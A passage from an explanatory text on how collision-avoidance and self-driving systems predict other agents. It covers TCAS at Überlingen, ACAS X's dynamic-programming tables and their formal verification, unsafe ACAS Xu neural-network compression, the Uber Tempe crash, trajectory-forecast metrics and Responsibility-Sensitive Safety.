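Each party acted on a forecast of what the others would do. The controller expected the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet, and the BFU concluded that his instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued advisories. He could not know about the advisories, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. The Tupolev crew also expected the Boeing to stay level. They did not take into account that an advisory to climb very probably meant that the other crew had just received one to descend. The Boeing's captain descended as TCAS had ordered, which his training required. The controller's instructions to the Tupolev went out on the frequency that the Boeing was also using, so there was a sign that both aircraft were being sent down. But the captain was flying alone while his copilot returned to his seat, and he continued to descend.

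TCAS also contained a model of behaviour: it gives the two crews opposite instructions because its designers assumed that both would obey. If one crew ignores its instruction, the other can usually still gain some separation by obeying. If one crew does the reverse of its instruction while the other obeys, both aircraft climb or both descend.

Version 7 of the equipment, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its first advisory, but only under four conditions. At least 9 seconds had to have passed since that advisory, and at least 4 seconds had to remain before the expected collision. The forecast separation had to be more than 100 feet and greater in the new direction than in the old. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. The designers set these limits because pilots would stop trusting equipment that often reversed its advice. The BFU found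 that the conditions for a reversal never arose as the two aircraft descended together.

The rules had not clearly ruled out the crew's choice. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures stated that nothing should prevent captains from using their best judgement. One passage of the Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but another said that the most important means of avoiding a collision were looking out and correctly following the controller's instructions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom, without simulator practice, but the BFU thought they would have followed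 it if the controller had not spoken first.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO revised its operating procedures accordingly in November 2003. In its final report in 2004, the BFU asked for uniform rules, better training and a data link to show advisories to controllers. These measures make pilots easier for TCAS and other pilots to predict.

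Engineers also changed the equipment so that it relies less on the assumption that crews obey. TCAS II version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is following its coordinated advice. If it is not, the system can reverse the advice to the crew that is complying. European rules have required this version on airliners since December 2015.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The FAA also sponsored a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the version for large aircraft, which issues vertical advice as TCAS does. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For an encounter with one aircraft, the development version studied in the paper could issue one of 16 advisories, from "do not climb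 at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more", or tell the crew that no action was necessary.

Its designers did not write a rule for each situation. They described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model that moves in steps and in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. They then gave values to events. A near-collision has a large negative value, and issuing an advisory has a small one, because pilots lose confidence in equipment that interrupts them without need. A computer finds the action with the highest expected total:

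V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ].

Here s is the current state, described by quantities such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative height and their speeds, and a is a possible advisory. R(s, a) is the immediate value of giving that advisory in that state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state one step later will be s′, and V(s′) is the highest expected total value from s′ onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states.

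The equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of later ones, so the computer starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table of scores for every action at a grid of sample states. The computer does this heavy computation before the aircraft takes off. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and, with some additional rules, gives the advice with the highest score.

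### What the designers assume about the pilot

The probabilities P include a forecast of what the pilot will do. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that forecast. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, on course to meet in 20 seconds. The system can advise a climb now, or wait and decide again when 10 seconds remain. In 70% of such encounters, the other aircraft turns away before then and the danger passes. A near-collision has a value of −1,000 and each advisory a value of −1.

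The manoeuvre itself is realistic. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. This gains about 211 feet in 10 seconds but only 86 feet in 5. Since the aircraft need more than 100 feet of vertical separation, advice at 10 seconds is early enough if the pilot reacts at once, but not if the pilot takes 5 seconds to react.

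If the pilot always obeys at once, advising at 10 seconds is worth −1 and prevents the near-collision. Waiting at 20 seconds is therefore worth 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, which is better than the −1 for advising immediately. If the pilot always takes 5 seconds, nothing at the later decision helps, and waiting is worth 0.3 × (−1,000) = −300. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Assumed pilot | Value of advising at 20 s | Value of waiting | Better choice at 20 s |
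|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys at once | −1 | −0.3 | Wait |
| Obeys after 5 seconds | −1 | −300 | Advise |
| Obeys each advisory at once with a chance of 50% | −76 | −150 | Advise |
| Never obeys | −301 | −300 | Wait |

The late pilot and the unreliable pilot both need earlier advice, the unreliable one because an early advisory leaves time for another. The last row follows from the values, although it looks absurd, because advice that nobody will follow only interrupts the pilot. A designer who is too pessimistic about pilots can therefore produce a system that gives no advice when it could help.

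In the actual design, the specification assumes that a pilot starts to follow an initial advisory within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of g. For a later, stronger advisory, it assumes 3 seconds and a third of g. The table's advice also depends on the previous advisory and whether the pilot was complying with it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's captain began to descend after about two seconds. The Tupolev crew fits none of the four rows above, because they flew in the opposite direction to their advisory rather than responding late or not at all. A designer who wants to allow for such a crew has to estimate how likely they are, and the higher the estimate, the less attractive it is to rely on coordinated advice.

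### Proving which advice is safe

A table that maximises an expected value can still give bad advice in situations that seem rare or that the model represents inaccurately. Jeannin, Platzer and their colleagues wanted a formal verification that would cover every position and speed within its assumptions. They could not apply their methods directly to the table, which defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space. An aircraft may cross many of these regions during one encounter while its advice changes, and a proof would have to combine all the regions with the continuous motion of two aircraft.

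They therefore left the table aside at first and worked out, for each advisory, where the other aircraft could be without any risk of a near-collision if the pilot followed the advice. The answer depends only on the motion of the aircraft and the meaning of the advisory. Once they had proved it, they could compare it with the table's recommendations. The proofs keep quantities such as speeds and pilot delay as symbols, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

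Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot can comply in infinitely many ways, by accelerating harder or climbing faster than required. But all these paths lie on or above one path, on which the pilot does the minimum. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed v and accelerates at a towards the required speed w, its height above the starting point after t seconds on this lowest path is

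h(t) = vt + ½at² while it is accelerating, and

h(t) = wt − (w − v)² / 2a after that.

With v = 0, w = 25 feet per second and a equal to a quarter of g, the second line gives the 211 feet at 10 seconds used above. The other aircraft is safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Within 500 feet horizontally, no position above the path counts as safe, because the pilot is free to climb faster. For advice to descend, the same rule applies with up and down reversed.

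The researchers used KeYmaera X, a program that checks logical proofs about moving systems, to prove that no near-collision can occur as long as every advisory satisfies this condition. The proof holds whichever complying path the pilot chooses and however often the system changes its advice. They also proved that the calculation for a head-on encounter extends to aircraft that meet at other angles.

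The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, at constant horizontal speed, and that the other aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate. It also assumes that the pilot who receives the advice complies within a set delay, with at least the specified acceleration. Until then, that pilot may move up or down in any way within a limit. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions weaken the guarantee. It does not cover an encounter like the one at Überlingen, which broke two of the assumptions because one aircraft did not comply and the other changed its vertical speed.

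Advice can be reasonable without being safe for ever. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it only if the danger persists. The researchers therefore defined a weaker condition that they call "safeable". An advisory is safeable if following it for a limited time causes no near-collision and a later advisory can still keep the aircraft apart. If an advisory fails this test, it may already be too late to prevent a near-collision.

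### Where the table and the proof disagreed

The comparison used the thirteenth development version of the table. Its sample of about 648 billion states combines 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 possibilities for the previous advisory, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles. A cluster of ten computers, each with 48 processor cores, took about eight days to check them.

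The researchers counted a conflict when the table's advisory failed the proven condition although another available advisory met it. Under the strict condition, they found about 15 billion conflicts. When they tried many of these cases in the full ACAS X system, it often resolved the encounter with later advice, which is why they developed the safeable condition. That reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot:

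| Assumed flying outside the advice | No delay | 1 s delay | 3 s delay | 5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no vertical acceleration | 266 million | 100 million | 39 million | 32 million |
| Vertical acceleration up to half of g | 399 million | 164 million | 669 million | 899 million |

In the upper row, the slowest pilot produces the fewest conflicts because the table's choice counts as a conflict only where there is a better alternative, and a delay leaves fewer states in which any advisory is provably good enough. This does not mean that slow pilots are safer. The number of states in which no advisory is provably good enough rose from 11.0 billion without delay to 11.6 billion with a 5-second delay. In the lower row, it rose to 14.2 billion.

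In the lower row, the pilot can do nearly the worst thing possible before complying. A pilot who accelerates downward at half of g for 5 seconds loses about 200 feet and is descending at over 4,800 feet per minute when the climb should start. The researchers concede that this may be unrealistic. The row also allows for a pilot who overreacts to the advice. The two rows give a range for the effect of pilot behaviour, but neither gives the chance of a collision, because the sample states are not equally common in real traffic and the proven conditions are sometimes stricter than necessary.

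In one conflict with the strict condition, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The other starts 600 feet higher and is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, the first gains 660 feet and the other loses 500, so the first passes 560 feet above the other. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, with an acceleration of a quarter of g, the aircraft gains only another 68 feet and passes about 32 feet below the other one. The advice would create a near-collision unless the system corrected it in time.

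Jeannin and colleagues partly defend such advice. An aircraft in a steep climb may be more likely to level off soon than to keep climbing, and a table built on that expectation can give advice that looks wrong if the aircraft keeps climbing. The disagreement is then about how pilots usually fly, not about the geometry. In this case, however, the development team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was changing it.

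A later correction cannot prevent every near-collision. In another example, two descending aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, at 90 feet per second. The higher one is 300 feet above the other and descending faster. The table's advisory for the pilot of the lower aircraft is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to comply and cannot start following a corrected advisory until 7 seconds after the first, no available correction prevents a near-collision. An initial advisory to stop descending, or to climb, would have prevented it.

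The comparison covered only the sample states, not the values ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. The researchers therefore call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. Its strength is that it did not use the designers' model. They contrast it with work by von Essen and Giannakopoulou, who calculated the probabilities of unwanted events from a Markov decision process like the one behind the table, and so inherited many of its assumptions. They make a similar point about an early proof for TCAS by Lygeros and Lynch (1997), which assumed that one aircraft would end up being told to climb and the other to descend, then calculated how far apart they would pass.

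In 2017, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues removed some of the restrictions. Their *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* allows both aircraft to turn and to vary their vertical acceleration, and it covers coordinated advice to two crews. They used it to evaluate version 15 of the ACAS X table on part of its range. The method still needs limits on how each aircraft may accelerate, because no advice is safe if a pilot may manoeuvre without limit.

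Simulation can include sensor errors and variations in the pilot's response, which these proofs leave out. Developers have run ACAS X through large numbers of artificial encounters, some based on recorded flights. The results estimate how often the system fails in traffic like that in the simulation.

### Neural networks for uncrewed aircraft

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. It can advise turns. The early prototype that researchers have studied most had five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action. The prototype's table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together needed only about 3 megabytes.

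The prototype selects a network based on the previous advisory (one of five) and the time until the aircraft will be at the same height (one of nine set values). The selected network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores the five possible actions. An engineer can read the advice for a given situation from a table, but the networks spread the same information over about 600,000 numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a particular situation.

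The compressed prototype attracted many computer scientists because its task was important and its networks were small enough to allow proofs about their behaviour. Most of these proofs concern the output of a single network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the example of proving that the network will command a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers every combination of inputs in a specified range.

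The system can satisfy this property and still let the aircraft collide, because the property doesn't require the turn to come early enough or go the right way. It also covers only one decision, while the system makes a new one every second and may switch to a different network each time. A prototype that commanded strong left and strong right turns in alternate seconds would satisfy the property and fly almost straight into the other aircraft. Ruling this out requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the networks' commands, the aircraft's movement and the resulting inputs until the encounter ends.

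### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran carried out such an analysis for the whole range of speeds and directions the prototype was meant to handle. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the uncrewed aircraft follows each command exactly and at once. These assumptions favour the prototype, since a fielded system would have to cope with manoeuvring aircraft, delays and sensor errors. If the prototype fails even under these assumptions, the failure cannot be due to bad data or a slow response to commands.

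The researchers worked backwards from the collisions instead of following every possible encounter forwards. They divided all the ways in which two aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other at the same height into 1,267,200 groups, by position, speed, heading and previous command. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the system had given a particular command. They then ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether the system would have given that command. If it would not, the path was impossible and they dropped it; otherwise they went back another second. A path that reached a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, was a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

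To keep the number of states finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks. A collision found this way might result from the rounding, so they replayed it on the original networks with exact values. If the collision did not recur, they made the grid finer and tried again.

With the first, coarse grid, the search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, a fast aircraft approaches a slow uncrewed one. The system commands a turn as soon as the fast aircraft comes into range, but the uncrewed aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. The system would have needed to detect the fast aircraft from further away.

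In another, more troubling case, the other aircraft approaches from behind while the uncrewed aircraft is already moving out of its path. The networks command a turn back into that path, and the two collide. They would have missed each other without the system. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the other aircraft passes directly behind, and the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The network therefore receives a very different input, although the aircraft's position has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

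They then looked for conditions in which the prototype was safe. The proof succeeds for the version with rounded inputs if the uncrewed aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system. The safe range begins at about 590 knots, while the planned cruising speed of the Boeing at Überlingen was 463 knots, so the range excludes most aircraft that might use the system. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and it does not automatically apply to the networks without rounding.

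### What simulation had missed

Developers had already tested the neural-network prototype in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor errors and with manoeuvres drawn from statistical models of real flights. The probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 10,000. Engineers usually calculate how much a system reduces the number of near-collisions compared with flying without it. This is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but it can show an improvement even when the system causes some near-collisions, as long as it prevents more. The uncrewed aircraft that turned back into danger would make the measured improvement only slightly smaller.

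Bak and Tran ran their own simulations under the same ideal assumptions as their proof, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When one was climbing or descending towards the other's height, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. By the zero-failure bound, a batch with no collisions shows only that the rate is below about 2 in a million, and an engineer who ran one such batch could have reported that bound correctly without knowing that collisions occurred at all.

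The simulations also missed the less obvious failures. Nearly all the collisions they produced involved a very slow uncrewed aircraft and a very fast intruder. In encounters where the height difference was changing, the fastest uncrewed aircraft to collide in a simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Random sampling finds failures in proportion to how common they are in the sample, while the search looked for them directly.

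Other researchers included some real-world imperfections in a closed-loop proof by analysing a simplified system related to the prototype, using a method that can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a delayed pilot. But they fixed both aircraft at a single speed, and the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran, who allowed no such imperfections, needed about a minute for a similar problem with the same fixed speeds. Proofs that allow for imperfect behaviour have so far covered only a few speeds, not the full range covered by proofs that assume perfect behaviour.

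These collisions involve an early research prototype that no one flies. The ACAS Xu standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2020 uses lookup tables instead of the 45 networks. The findings matter mainly for verification methods, because years of proofs about individual networks had not revealed that the whole system could steer an aircraft into a collision.

### Drones that meet crewed aircraft

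Most airliners still carry TCAS II. In 2018, RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace it. In 2022, RTCA added a standard for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. But most drones fly low, near helicopters and light aircraft that may carry neither TCAS II nor ACAS X and may not broadcast their position.

The basic rules for small drones therefore rely on a person watching the sky. In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight and give way to all other aircraft. European Regulation 2019/947 also requires pilots in its lowest-risk category to keep the drone in sight, generally below 120 metres, and to stop the flight if it endangers another aircraft. Under these rules, a helicopter crew does not have to predict what the drone will do, much as some vessels at sea can expect others to keep clear.

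This arrangement does not work for drones that fly out of their pilot's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for such flights, known as Part 108, under which drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. In much of the low-altitude airspace away from airports, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. That assumes its pilot can see a small drone in time, which the FAA's existing rules never required. European rules also aim to make crewed aircraft easier to predict. Since January 2023, crewed aircraft that enter designated drone airspace, known as U-space, without being under air traffic control have had to signal their position electronically.

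For riskier flights, European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which sets targets for detect-and-avoid equipment. In the airspace where encounters are most likely, the equipment must cut the collision risk to a tenth of what it would be without the equipment. In the two less demanding classes, the limits are about a third and two thirds. These targets are averages of the kind Bak and Tran criticised, so equipment can meet them and still sometimes turn a drone towards an aircraft it would otherwise have missed.

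## How a self-driving car forecasts the people around it

Unlike an airliner, a pedestrian can stop, turn or step off a kerb within a second, and a self-driving car may have to forecast the movements of dozens of people and vehicles at once. In March 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian after its software had forecast her movements wrongly for more than four seconds.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 accident report.

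The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software used their data to put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the class then determined the object's goal. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could extrapolate that person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

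Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
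| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it also stopped using her earlier positions, as if she were a new object. Speed can't be calculated from one position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When she kept a class long enough to have a short history, the software wrongly predicted that she would move up the left lane, parallel to the car, because it assumed that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle does.

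A program that simply assumed she would keep walking, without identifying what she was, would have forecast her path correctly in time for the car to stop. The distances in the accident report imply that she covered about 3 metres in the 1.7 seconds between the first detection and entering the left lane. At that pace, she would cross the left lane in a little over two seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact, which agrees with the record. When she entered the left lane, the car was still 74 metres away and needed less than half that distance to stop.

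### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In such cases, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause needless, violent manoeuvres.

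After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Braking at once could have made the collision less severe but could not have prevented it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But if Uber's other limit, on how quickly braking could build up, had still applied, the car would have hit her at 30 mph or more, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

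Uber relied on the safety driver for emergencies. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet. The car did not alert her when the one-second delay began. Video shows that she spent 34% of the time in motion looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

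Uber was therefore predicting the behaviour of its own employee as well as that of pedestrians. The NTSB cites research showing that the less often automation fails, the worse people become at monitoring it. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, but Uber then gave both people's jobs to one. The company had cameras facing the drivers but seldom reviewed the video.

Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they met such people routinely, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber's list of earlier incidents contains no case of a test car hitting a pedestrian. Even if each trip counts as an independent trial of unchanged software, that record shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such collisions was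 below about one in 17,000 trips.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision. When Uber ran the newer software on the sensor data from the crash, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied, so the result is good evidence that they fixed the known faults but weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

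The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Learning paths from recorded traffic

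Uber's engineers had written down which goals each class of road user could have. Developers increasingly use learned motion forecasting instead, in which they train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict how people and vehicles will move. The network receives the recent positions of each road user, often with a detailed map, and outputs possible paths for the next few seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the car's own path, uses these forecasts to decide when to brake or change lanes.

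The network usually predicts several paths, each with a probability, because a single best guess can be a path that nobody would take. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a kerb wait and the other half walk 6 metres across the road. A network trained to predict one endpoint with the least squared error will predict that a pedestrian ends up 3 metres out, in the middle of the traffic. With two paths at 50% each, the planner can prepare for a crossing without assuming that one will happen.

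Researchers score a path by its average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂(t) − p(t)‖.

Here p̂(t) is the predicted position at time step t, p(t) is the actual position, and the bars denote the distance between them. The sum runs over all T steps. If a forecast is wrong by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 2 metres. When a forecast contains several paths, the usual score is minADE, the lowest ADE among them.

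The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths ends within a set distance, commonly 2 metres, of where the road user actually ended up.

### When a low error hides a dangerous forecast

In an invented example, two forecasters are each tested on 100 pedestrians, of whom 99 stay on the pavement and one steps into the road. The first is wrong by 0.3 metres for the 99 and by 6 metres for the one who steps out, so its average error is 0.36 metres. The second is wrong by 0.5 metres for everyone. The first has the lower average error, although it fails in the only case where the car has to brake. Its miss rate would be one in 100, the same as if it had failed on a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

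ADE also ignores the direction of an error. If a car ahead is 2 metres further along its lane than predicted, the difference usually doesn't matter for planning, but a pedestrian who is 2 metres further to the side than predicted may be in front of the car. Scoring only the best of several predicted paths, as minADE does, adds another problem, because the planner has to act before it is clear which path is best. A network could include the correct path, give it a probability of 1% and still get a perfect minADE, while the car drives as though the pedestrian will stay put.

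*Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed separate measures for two kinds of forecasting mistake. Missing a real conflict makes the car less safe, while predicting one that never happens makes the ride less comfortable because the car brakes unnecessarily. In the paper's simulator, the safety measure identified unsafe events much more clearly than displacement error did. Uber faced the same two kinds of mistake in Tempe, where it accepted slower reactions to real hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms.

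Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested 9,059 scenarios from real traffic and found only a weak relationship between a forecaster's average displacement error (ADE) and how well a car drove using its forecasts. They argue that accuracy matters most in simple scenes such as a steady motorway, while at a busy junction the forecasts should cover every plausible manoeuvre. Their score therefore estimates how critical a scene is and, in critical scenes, gives more weight to how widely the predicted paths spread. They report that it tracks driving performance better than ADE. However, a forecaster can also increase the spread by predicting paths that nobody would take.

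### Forecasts that depend on what the car does

Tests on recorded traffic also cannot show how a forecast changes what happens next, because the recording fixes what everyone did. On a real road, the forecast affects how the self-driving car moves, and other people then react to the car.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, examined how forecasting errors relate to driving performance, which they measured as a combination of safety, average speed and smoothness. They tested ten forecasting methods, from one that assumes constant speed to several neural networks, with two planners in a traffic simulator. Driving performance correlated strongly with errors measured while the forecaster was helping to steer the simulated car, but not with errors on recorded data. Computing time also mattered, because an accurate forecast is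 less useful if the planner has to wait for it. The simulated drivers followed a motion model, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that real people may react differently.

A planner therefore needs to predict what others will do if the car takes a particular action. Suppose a self-driving car needs to move into the next lane, in front of another car. In the recordings, the driver behind slows down 80% of the time when someone starts to merge and 5% of the time when nobody does. Someone starts to merge in 10% of the recorded cases. A forecast that ignores the car's own action gives the driver a 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5% chance of slowing, so a planner that relies on it may wait indefinitely. The robot in the crowded corridor got stuck for the same reason.

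The 80% figure may instead be too high. Drivers often start to merge because the person behind has already begun to make room, so the recordings overstate how often merging makes the other driver slow. A planner that used the figure would try to merge where no gap is opening. To measure the real effect, engineers need to compare situations that differ only in the car's action, or run experiments in which they vary that action. Such experiments are risky on a public road, so realistic simulated drivers are valuable.

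### Simulated traffic and its scores

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, is the best-known public test of such simulated road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), an entrant must simulate up to 128 road users for 8 seconds and produce 32 different versions of each scene. The scoring software estimates how probable the recorded events were, based on those 32 versions. For example, it sorts a car's simulated speeds at a given moment into a histogram, and the entrant scores well if the car's real speed falls in a bin that contains many of the simulated speeds.

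*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes nine such comparisons in three groups: how road users move, how they interact, and whether they stay within the road layout. Collisions count for more than most other features. The weighted total is a realism score, and higher is better.

Several recent methods have almost the same score. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7857 for a competitor, RLFTSim. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a third, SMART-R1, at 0.7855 on the 2025 leaderboard, with a minADE of 1.30 metres. That paper's own simulator scored 0.7145, with a minADE of 1.80 metres, but it lets engineers adjust how individual road users behave, which helps them create rare situations. Scores from different years are not directly comparable because the 2025 rules added red-light violations. *RLFTSim*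 (2026) had to assume a perfect score on that item for all models to put them on one scale.

Simulated drivers with higher realism scores do not always drive more sensibly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score in the comparison, 0.755, but it collided more often and completed its trips less often than drivers that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. An engineer who tests a self-driving car among the higher-scoring drivers may see crashes that result more from flaws in the simulation than from flaws in the car.

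Forecasts for different road users also have to be compatible with one another. At a narrow junction where either of two cars may go first, a separate forecast for each car can be plausible, yet together the forecasts may have both cars going through at once. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes joint measures, which score several road users' paths together to account for this.

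Rare behaviour is hard to test in this way. If a simulator gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping into the road, about 72% of sets of 32 versions will not include that step (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). The benchmark also scores only some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the selection favours those whose later movements were recorded for long enough, so a person who appears only briefly between parked cars is more likely to be left out. The scores are reasonable evidence about ordinary traffic over 8 seconds, but they provide little evidence about how people would respond to a car that behaves unlike any in the recordings.

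### Bounds instead of forecasts

A different approach assumes limits on what other people will do and keeps the car safe as long as they stay within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed such a system, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argued that neither road tests nor simulation could prove a car safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the paper suggested that the public would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take around 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. The paper objected to simulation because a simulator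 might match reality for one version of the software but not for the next. If the new version sometimes makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers, the simulator may have no model of their confusion.

RSS turns five ordinary rules of careful driving into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
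- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the model imagines that the car in front brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The car behind needs some time to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_acc × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_acc)² / (2 × b_rear) − v_f² / (2 × b_front),

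or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the response time. During the response, the rear car accelerates by at most a_acc. After that, it brakes by at least b_rear, while the front car brakes by at most b_front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

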